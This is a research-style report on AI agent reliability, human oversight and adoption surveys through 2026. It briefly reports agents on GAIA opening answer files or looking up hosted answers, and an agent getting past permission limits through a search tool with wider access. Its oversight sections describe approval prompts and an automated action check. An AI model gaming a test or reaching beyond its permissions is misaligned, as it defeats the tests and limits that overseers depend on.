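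A falling failure rate might mean that agents recover from their mistakes, and Hamilton suggests that people's lower $k$ reflects better error correction. But METR's data cover only how long each task takes a person and whether the agent completed it, not when in a run the agent went wrong. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task were constant, so the long tasks that agents complete may be the easier ones.

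METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to its 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates.

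### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested reliability more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 (an earlier version of the study covered 14). They divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

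| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; use of resources such as time and money |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changed conditions | Tool faults; changed data formats and tool interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
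| Safety | Whether it keeps to its rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them | Compliance; harm severity |

The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The study also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. An agent can repeatedly fail a task because the answer key is wrong, so errors in the benchmark may explain some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's repeated failures in 2024.

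Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then gave it five rewordings of each task, gave its tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount.

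Outcome consistency depends on $\hat{p}$, the proportion of the five runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. The researchers score each task with this formula and average the scores:

$$\text{task score} = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the formula in an earlier version of the study used an estimate of variance that was too large by a factor of 5/4. Every task with mixed results came out at −0.25, which the researchers' program rounded up to zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers spotted the error. The published version corrects it, so consistency figures from the earlier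 version are out of date.

The main measure of predictability comes from the Brier score, a standard way of marking forecasts. The researchers again score each task and take the average. If $c$ is the agent's confidence in its work, from 0 to 1, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is:

$$\text{task score} = 1-(c-y)^2$$

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it claims 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that claims 70% confidence on everything could be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help decide which cases an employee should check.

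The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the harm when it does. The overall reliability score is the average of the other three dimensions. It excludes safety because averaging could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

### Small gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers added the newest models for the published version and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

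Agents now handle technical faults well. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, by about a quarter for the worst-affected agent. This is a problem for customer service, where people word similar complaints differently.

Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination did not improve reliably. The tracker measures discrimination as the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent (80.0% accuracy) scored 0.54. The shop therefore can't rely on an agent's own confidence to identify the cases that should go to an employee, and would have to find them by testing.

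Agents broke fewer rules than before, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. They tended to take the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

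An agent's consistency also depends on the type of task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. An organisation that tested GPT-5.5 only on structured customer-service tasks would overestimate how consistently it handles open-ended research.

An agent can also be consistent by failing the same tasks every time. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, completed only 20.5% of the tasks on τ-bench but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. On GAIA, the least accurate agent succeeded 12.9% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any agent in the table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

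Consistency can fall as accuracy rises, which complicates comparing the two. If an agent's chance of completing a task rises from 10% to 50%, its expected consistency on that task over five runs falls from about 0.71 to 0.20. Consistency rises again only once the agent succeeds more often than it fails. Some of the flat trend in consistency may therefore come from models that used to fail certain tasks every time and now complete them sometimes. The inconsistency is still a problem for customers, who would get different answers to the same request.

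The two scales also make the difference look larger than it may be. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker has 16.7% accuracy and 0.69 reliability, while the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Reliability starts high, partly because even weak agents cope with tool faults, so it has less room to rise. The top agent's shortfall from perfect accuracy is about 70% smaller than the bottom agent's, and its shortfall from perfect reliability is about 58% smaller. By this measure reliability still lags, but by much less.

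In *New Paper*, an essay on the earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. Extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also accept that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments.

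Reliability needs a separate measure because two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in ways that matter very differently to their users, like the erratic and consistent agents above. A more basic objection to measuring it is that a capable enough agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would be true of an agent with perfect accuracy, but current agents are well short of that. Consistency isn't always desirable, though. Someone using an agent to come up with ideas would not want the same list every time.

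### Targets in aviation and industry

Rabanser and colleagues compare agents with systems whose failures can kill people. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They also cite the strictest level of an international standard for industrial safety systems, Safety Integrity Level 4, which they give as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

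An agent's accuracy isn't directly comparable with either target, because both concern dangerous failures rather than mistakes in general, such as refunding the wrong amount. The researchers suggest an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone where the stakes are high, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. At 99.999%, a shop's agent handling 20,000 complaints a day would average one mistake every five days.

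Showing that an agent meets such a standard would take a lot of testing. If an agent completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. The study's 26 τ-bench tasks, with five runs each, make 130 trials under normal conditions. Even if an agent passed all of them, its true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, and probably higher, because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability would take around 3,000 varied trials without a failure, and 99.999% would take around 300,000.

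Many uses need far less reliability than this. If a programmer reviews every change that a coding agent suggests, a bad suggestion mostly wastes time, and Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide use of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this kind of review. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. This is one reason developers restrict what agents can do and have people check their work.

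### What the tests leave out, and newer models

The study covers only two kinds of work and uses one scaffold for each. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page, so an agent with a high robustness score might still be easy to manipulate. Where they could, the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be with the settings that give the best accuracy.

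The original tests also had faults. On GAIA, some agents could open a file containing the answer, see the benchmark's name in a file path, or look up the answers on websites that hosted them. Missing software made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet, which would have looked like consistent failure. Princeton fixed these problems for the published version.

The study's biggest limitation at the end of 2026 is the age of its models. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On 25 November 2026, the tracker had no results for Anthropic's Fable models, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The study is therefore good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy until about mid-2026, but it can't show whether this is still true of the latest models.

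Evidence on newer models is thinner. Toloka, which sells data for AI development, tests agents on routine business tasks that it has never published online. It runs each task five times and counts it as solved only if all five runs succeed. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka reported that the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, solved 52% of the tasks. By June 2026 it had tested 28 models, and Claude Fable 5 led with 57.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 50.1%, according to Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*.

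The rise of almost eight points from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 suggests that reliability can improve quickly between models. But 57.8% is hard to interpret without the success rate for single runs. An agent with an independent 90% chance on every task would score about 59%, almost the same as one that always solved the same 58% of tasks and always failed the rest, though the second would be far easier to manage. Toloka also has a commercial interest in showing that agents have weaknesses that better data might fix. And the later report put the GPT-5.5 family at around 46% to 48%, below the earlier 52%, so the tasks or settings had probably changed between reports.

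A smaller test shows that a consistent failure can disappear with a new model. In September 2026, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, published results for 17 models, each of which attempted every task three times. Claude Fable 5 scored 90% overall but failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security tester's report. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed every problem in that report, although its overall score was only two points higher. An organisation that had learned to give such tasks to people would have had to test Fable 5.1 to find out that this was no longer necessary, and to check whether the new model had other weaknesses.

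## How working agents are built and limited

Companies put agents into production well before the agents were reliable. To find out how, Pan and colleagues studied working systems from April to November 2025, when the leading models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six with one in a final pilot. They also ran the survey described earlier, which received 86 responses about systems in production or pilot.

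The survey had 47 questions, nearly all of them optional, and many people skipped the later ones, so the percentages are based on very different numbers of answers.

| Finding | Share | Answers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| The agent follows a predefined workflow | 80% | 16 of 20 interviewed teams |
| The team uses models without further training | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
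| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |
| The main users are the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 survey responses |
| Core technical performance ranks first among five concerns | 38% | 29 survey responses |

These samples are small. Even if the 31 people who answered the question about checking were a random sample of all builders, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%.

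### Short runs and fixed workflows

Most of the agents do little before a person gets involved, with 68% running at most ten steps and 47% at most four. People working on prototypes and research systems more often reported tens of steps or no limit at all. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately cut an agent's autonomy as it moves towards production, and the interviews support this. But the survey compares different systems at one time, so the difference may partly arise because prototypes that run for many steps seldom reach production.

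The agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians is typical of those built by the 16 teams with predefined workflows. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to complete each step but can't reorder the steps or set itself a new goal. Under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, this is closer to a workflow. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent moves code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, in a closed environment with strict automatic checks.

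Teams also kept their use of models simple. Fourteen of the 20 used a model as its maker supplied it and controlled it through written instructions. Further training takes a lot of work, and a team may have to repeat it whenever the supplier replaces the model. Even without such training, instructions and tests written for the old model can stop working with a new one, so some teams kept an old model running alongside its successor. Models with better benchmark scores did not always work better for them.

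Most of these systems did not have to respond immediately. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept a wait of minutes or longer for a result, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. Tolerating a delay makes human review much easier to arrange than it is for a voice agent, where nobody can check each sentence before the caller hears it. A nurse, for example, can check an insurance request before it goes out.

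### How unreliable agents reach production

Pan and colleagues note that these agents were in production even though reliability was the main difficulty for the people building them. They attribute this to teams restricting what an agent can do and where, so that its mistakes cause little damage.

The most common restriction in the interviews was read-only access, which six teams used to let an agent look at a system but not change it. When a company's online service fails, for example, the incident-response agent investigates, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and engineers carry out the repair. A wrong diagnosis may waste their time or mislead them, but the agent can't make the failure worse by itself. Read-only access doesn't keep data confidential, however, because an agent can reveal whatever it can read. Of the fewer than 30 respondents who described their data, 69% had agents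 that retrieved confidential or sensitive information.

Three teams used a sandbox, a copy of the real system where mistakes have no outside effect. In one sandbox, an agent updates old code and tests its changes, which reach the real system only after passing automatic checks. This lets an agent make changes without much risk, but only where a program can recognise a bad result. The insurance team, for example, could not use a sandbox to check whether a treatment was medically necessary.

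The incident-response team also wrote a layer of software between the agent and the company's tools. The agent can call only the functions in that layer, which hides how the tools work underneath. This restriction applies whatever the model writes, just as a refund limit built into a shop's payment software would.

Another team gave its agent, which assists cloud engineers, the same permissions as the person using it. In principle, this stops employees from using the agent to open documents they couldn't open themselves. The team found this hard to achieve because an agent can get around the restriction when its tools and documents have conflicting permissions. For instance, a search tool with wider access than the employee might return text from a restricted file. Even when the restriction works, a senior engineer's agent can do as much damage as the engineer could.

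The last safeguard is human approval. Teams reported that mistakes became more common as tasks grew more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data, so they often had an expert check the result. Agents that serve outside customers tended to have the tightest limits, with mandatory approval at critical steps, a fixed sequence of actions and access only to chosen documents. Many teams also released their agents to colleagues first, since employees can catch mistakes before they leave the company. But 40% of the surveyed agents mainly served outside customers, as did 15 of the 20 in the interviews, where the customers were other businesses.

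Most of these measures leave the agent as unreliable as before. If an agent gets 10% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 1% of cases go wrong. If the reviewer gets tired and catches half, 5% go wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that companies can use unreliable agents, but much weaker evidence that the agents could do the same work alone.

### People as the main check

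Of the 31 respondents who described their checks, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined a model judge with human review. The study's summary describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on people, but the data don't show this because respondents reported only which methods their systems used.

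The insurance team combines these methods. A model scores each of the agent's outputs for confidence, and experts review those with low scores. They also check a random sample of the high-scoring outputs, because the scoring model can give a wrong output a high score. If 1,000 outputs score highly and 20 of them are wrong, experts who check 5% will find one mistake on average. That would alert them to a problem, but they would need to check many more outputs to estimate the error rate.

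Teams relied on people partly because they had few other ways to evaluate their agents. Fifteen of the 20 had no formal benchmark. Many used A/B tests instead, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. There is almost no public data for insurance approvals or incident response, and building a test set for such work took months of collecting and labelling. Feedback from real use is also slow. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

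Coding agents are easier to check, but their users still struggle to do so. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers supervise them by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. That is risky, because METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

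### What developers ranked first

Pan and colleagues asked survey respondents to rank five areas by their importance for developing and deploying the agent. Of the 29 who answered, eleven (38%) gave first place to core technical performance, which includes reliability, speed and the ability to serve more users. Five (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance. The other twelve chose data quality or the work of integrating and testing the system.

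These developers ranked getting the agent to work as their most pressing problem, but Pan and colleagues warn against concluding that they had solved the others. The categories also split up what governance usually covers. Accountability came under governance, privacy and regulation under compliance, and security under integration, while permissions and human approval had no category of their own. A developer who had spent months restricting an agent's access because it was unreliable might still have ranked technical performance first.

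Developers also see only part of what happens to an agent. They see failed runs and complaints from testers, but they may not hear from a patient whose approval arrives late, because the patient may never find out that an agent was involved. Legal and security staff may deal with problems that developers rarely hear about. If a company's lawyers stopped an agent before its pilot, it would not be among the 86 systems. In the interviews, five teams did report that older systems, with their existing security and compliance requirements, had limited what their agents could do or where they could use them.

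The study has other weaknesses. All participants volunteered, and the researchers found many of them through their own professional networks, a conference, a meetup and an online course. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe. The researchers relied on builders' accounts and did not audit the systems. They caution against using the figures as "fixed prevalence estimates". The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks, so teams may have loosened the limits on their agents since.

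### Longer runs and lighter supervision in 2026

The best evidence on this comes from records of how people use coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

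The long runs got steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people were learning to trust the agent, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than their users give them. Part of its evidence is a comparison with METR's time horizons, which Anthropic admits is imperfect because time horizons measure how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent runs. The horizons are also based on a 50% success rate in tests with no real consequences, which is a poor reason to stop supervising an agent.

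*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford University researchers, provides an outside check. It collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them, with data up to September 2026. Most of the sessions used Claude Code. Its median run lasted about 20 seconds, and the longest 0.1% of its runs lasted at least 55 minutes. Very long uninterrupted runs were rare in both sets of figures, but the populations differ, so the two sets don't form a trend.

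The share of sessions in which an agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Yet Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of its turns and responded to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. They did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The evidence on whether the agent asks for help when it should is therefore mixed.

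The number of actions gives a closer comparison with the ten-step limits of 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Some instructions therefore led to far more actions than a ten-step limit would allow, though many actions are as small as reading a file. Anthropic used a model to read the sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. These figures probably understate autonomy, because they leave out sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

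People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

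For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic had to infer supervision from individual actions. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably because approving each step is impractical when there are many. Complex tasks are also where agents make the most mistakes, according to the teams in the 2025 study.

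By mid-2026, step-by-step approval was becoming less common even as a default. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most requests probably concerned harmless commands, but Anthropic suspects that many users had stopped reading them. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few approvals at important points, like those in the customer-facing systems of 2025, than to dozens of small ones.

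On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these requests with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Large organisations had to opt in at first. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

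Read-only limits seem to have loosened as well. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that can change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. But Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Software development also accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the incident-response agent may still be unable to change anything.

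OpenAI's records show people giving agents larger jobs. By May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual users had given Codex, the company's coding agent, at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours (Virtualization Review, 2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year, and that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. A model estimated the length of the tasks, and the figures count what people requested, not what Codex completed.

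Even at OpenAI, where staff know the tools unusually well, more than half of the successful research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Staff also still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, as Fortune (2026) reported in September.

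Nearly all of this evidence concerns programming, where a developer can run the code, compare versions and undo a bad change. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work may take considerable effort. Pan and colleagues think human review could remain a deliberate part of the design even as models improve. That seems likely for the insurance agent, because its mistakes would take just as long to discover with a better model.

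## How many organisations use agents

Survey estimates published in 2026 of the share of organisations using agents range from under 20% to about 80%. *State of AI Agents*, by Databricks, which sells data and AI software, quotes a finding that 19% of organisations have deployed agents, mostly to a limited extent. *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, puts the rate at 54% for large US organisations and 80% for large US technology companies. Usage records from Claude Code and Codex can't show how many organisations use agents, because they cover only people who already have one.

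*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* covers technical leaders in the United States. Governments mostly ask about AI in general rather than agents specifically. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a US Census Bureau survey, and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar one. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is unusual among official sources because it has a separate figure for agents.

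| Source | Date of data | Who or what it covers | What it counts | Result | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 22% of smaller ones | McKinsey sells advice on AI |
| KPMG | February–March 2026 | 237 leaders of US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Deploying agents | 54% | Sells advice on AI |
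| Anthropic | Late 2025 | Over 500 US technical leaders | Agents for multi-stage workflows; coding agents for production code | 57%; 86% | Sells models and a coding agent |
| Databricks | July–October 2025 | Records of customers' use | Growth in systems with several agents | 327% in four months | Sells tools for building agents |
| DSIT | February–May 2025 | 3,500 UK businesses with at least five employees | Using or piloting "agentic AI" | About 1% | Government department that promotes AI adoption |
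| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | About 117,000 US businesses | Any AI in a business function in the past two weeks | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment | Official survey |
| ONS | June 2026 | UK businesses with at least 10 employees | At least one AI technology | 35% | Official survey |

The summary figures from Bonney and colleagues give only a rough upper limit on agent use, because they don't include a separate rate for agents. An agent is a kind of AI, so if firms answered accurately, fewer than one in five US firms was using an agent at the start of 2026.

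### Trying an agent and scaling one

McKinsey's survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which is close to how researchers define them. But respondents had to decide whether their own software met the definition. Pan and colleagues found that most working agents follow a predefined workflow, which can make that decision hard.

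In early 2025, DSIT's researchers telephoned UK businesses and found that 16% used some kind of AI. Of those, 7% were using or piloting agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. In follow-up interviews, few people had heard of agentic AI and very few could explain how it worked. Some businesses may have had an agent without knowing it, inside software they had bought. The survey also predates most of the growth that other surveys report, so its 1% figure is a poor guide to late 2026.

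Small changes in wording can greatly change survey results. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that the rate among manufacturers was 7.5 percentage points higher under the new question, at more than two and a half times the old rate. Few manufacturers can have adopted AI in the short time between the two versions, so most of the increase probably comes from the wording.

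Surveys also differ on how much an organisation must use agents to be counted as a user. McKinsey's results show how much this threshold affects the count, because they separate organisations that are experimenting with or piloting agents from those that are scaling them.

| Use of agents | Large organisations, 2025 | Large organisations, 2026 | Smaller organisations, 2025 | Smaller organisations, 2026 |
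|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |

McKinsey's summary gives a figure of 40%, but it would be equally accurate to say that 73% of large organisations use agents. The table also shows that the share of large organisations with no agents hardly changed over the year, so most of the growth in scaling came from organisations that were already trying agents out.

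An organisation counts as "scaling" agents even if it does so in only one business function, so a company scaling them only in its IT department is included in the 40%. About 20% of all respondents said their organisation was scaling agents across the enterprise. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked about each function separately, no more than 12% reported scaling agents in any given function.

KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar spread in a worldwide survey of 2,110 senior leaders. It found that 32% were deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% were coordinating several agents across their business, 59% in all. But KPMG classed only about 11% of the organisations as leaders, based on how well they had built AI into the way they operate.

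Anthropic's figures differ because they concern different products. In its survey, 86% of organisations used coding agents for production code, while 57% used agents for workflows with several stages and only 16% for processes that crossed teams or departments. A company can be among the 86% just by buying its programmers a subscription to a coding agent, but getting an agent to handle refunds across customer service, the warehouse and accounts takes much more work.

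Databricks doesn't give an adoption rate of its own. It reports that use of multi-agent systems on its platform grew by 327%, to just over four times its starting level, but the product behind the figure had only launched in July 2025. An increase from 100 customers to 427, or about 2% of the 20,000 organisations in the data, would produce the same percentage. The figure is good evidence that some customers wanted the product, but almost no evidence of how many organisations use agents.

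None of these categories requires evidence that an agent works. A shop that gives every complaint to a refund agent would count as scaling even if the agent got one case in ten wrong, so a high adoption rate doesn't show whether agents are ready for production.

### Counting firms and counting employees

A survey that gives every firm equal weight mostly describes small businesses, while one that weights firms by number of employees mostly describes large ones. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but provide 27% of jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs.

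A hypothetical group of 1,000 firms has 20,000 employees in total and is divided by size roughly as in the United States. In this example, 10% of the small firms, 20% of the medium-sized firms and 60% of the large firms use an agent, and the firms with agents have the average number of employees for their size group.

| Firm size | Firms | Employees | Firms that use an agent | Employees at those firms |
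|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 employees | 950 | 5,400 | 95 | 540 |
| 50–249 employees | 40 | 3,400 | 8 | 680 |
| 250 or more | 10 | 11,200 | 6 | 6,720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20,000 | 109 | 7,940 |

Surveys of the same economy can report very different rates of agent use without error or exaggeration. Suppose 109 of 1,000 firms use agents, and those firms employ 7,940 of the economy's 20,000 workers. A statistics office that counts firms would report 11%, while an economist who weights by employment would report 40%. If 6 of the 10 large firms use agents, a consultancy that surveys only large firms would report 60%, or 80% if two more were running pilots and it counted those too.

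The 40% is a share of firms, not of employees. If a quarter of the staff at those firms used an agent, about 10% of employees would be using one.

### Who answers and who sells

Weighting explains less of the disagreement between real surveys than this example might suggest. Allen compares the Census Bureau's 18% of firms with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey from November 2025, which found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. He thinks the gap is mainly due to differences in the sample and in what each survey counts. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* has since put the Census figure at 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between two surveys taken at about the same time, and the Atlanta figure is still more than twice as high.

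Part of the remaining difference between the two surveys probably comes from who answers them. The Atlanta survey goes to senior executives, who may know about AI projects across the company but may also feel pressure to report that they are using AI. Among the Census Bureau's respondents, 10–11% said they didn't know. Allen also suggests that the Census Bureau's respondents may report only substantial use, because the survey originally asked about AI use in production.

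UK estimates also vary widely. The ONS's figure for June 2026 was 35%, while a survey of senior executives that the ONS cites found 71%. *Major jump in tech adoption*, from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex, reports a figure of 54% from the British Chambers of Commerce, a business association. All three figures cover AI in general, so different definitions of "agent" can't explain the gap.

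Surveys of employees give different results again, because employees can use AI without their employer having adopted it. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of US workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work by March 2026. Many of these workers were light users, and 30% had not used it at all in the previous week. The 55% includes employees who ask a chatbot to tidy up an email, so it does not measure how many organisations run agents.

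The surveys of executives are also small. KPMG's second-quarter survey had 204 respondents, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points even if the sample is random. Its separate figures for asset managers and private equity firms, based on 100 leaders each quarter, show how unstable results from small samples can be. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that the share deploying agents rose from 24% in late 2025 to 39% in early 2026, then fell to 19% in May. The fall probably reflects a change in who answered or how they understood the question, since it's hard to believe that half of the firms with agents gave them up within three months.

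The Census Bureau received 117,000 answers, enough to make random error negligible, but only about 10% of the businesses it contacted replied. If firms that use AI were more or less willing to reply than others, the large sample would not correct the resulting bias.

McKinsey, KPMG, Anthropic and Databricks all benefit if executives believe their competitors already use agents. This probably affects whom they survey and which number they put in the headline more than it affects the answers. McKinsey published the flat result for smaller organisations and KPMG published a quarter without growth, though neither result helps to sell advice. Their figures are most useful for comparing one year with the next, provided the questions and the mix of respondents stay the same.

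### Profit and cancelled projects

McKinsey also asks whether AI has contributed to an organisation's earnings before interest and tax, a common measure of profit. In 2026, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of these earnings to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6% attributed 5% or more of earnings to AI and called its value "significant", the same share as in 2025.

These are respondents' own estimates and cover every kind of AI, so they don't measure the profit from agents alone. Companies may also need more than a year to turn a new agent into profit. Still, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose by 13 points without any visible rise in the share reporting profit from AI. By contrast, 80% of respondents to Anthropic's survey said their investments in agents already had a measurable economic impact. But that impact could include saving a team some hours without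 changing the company's profit.

The best-known forecast of failure comes from the research firm Gartner, which expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* that Gartner's main reasons are unclear value and failures of governance. The forecast period has more than a year left, but people sometimes quote the figure as though the cancellations had already happened.

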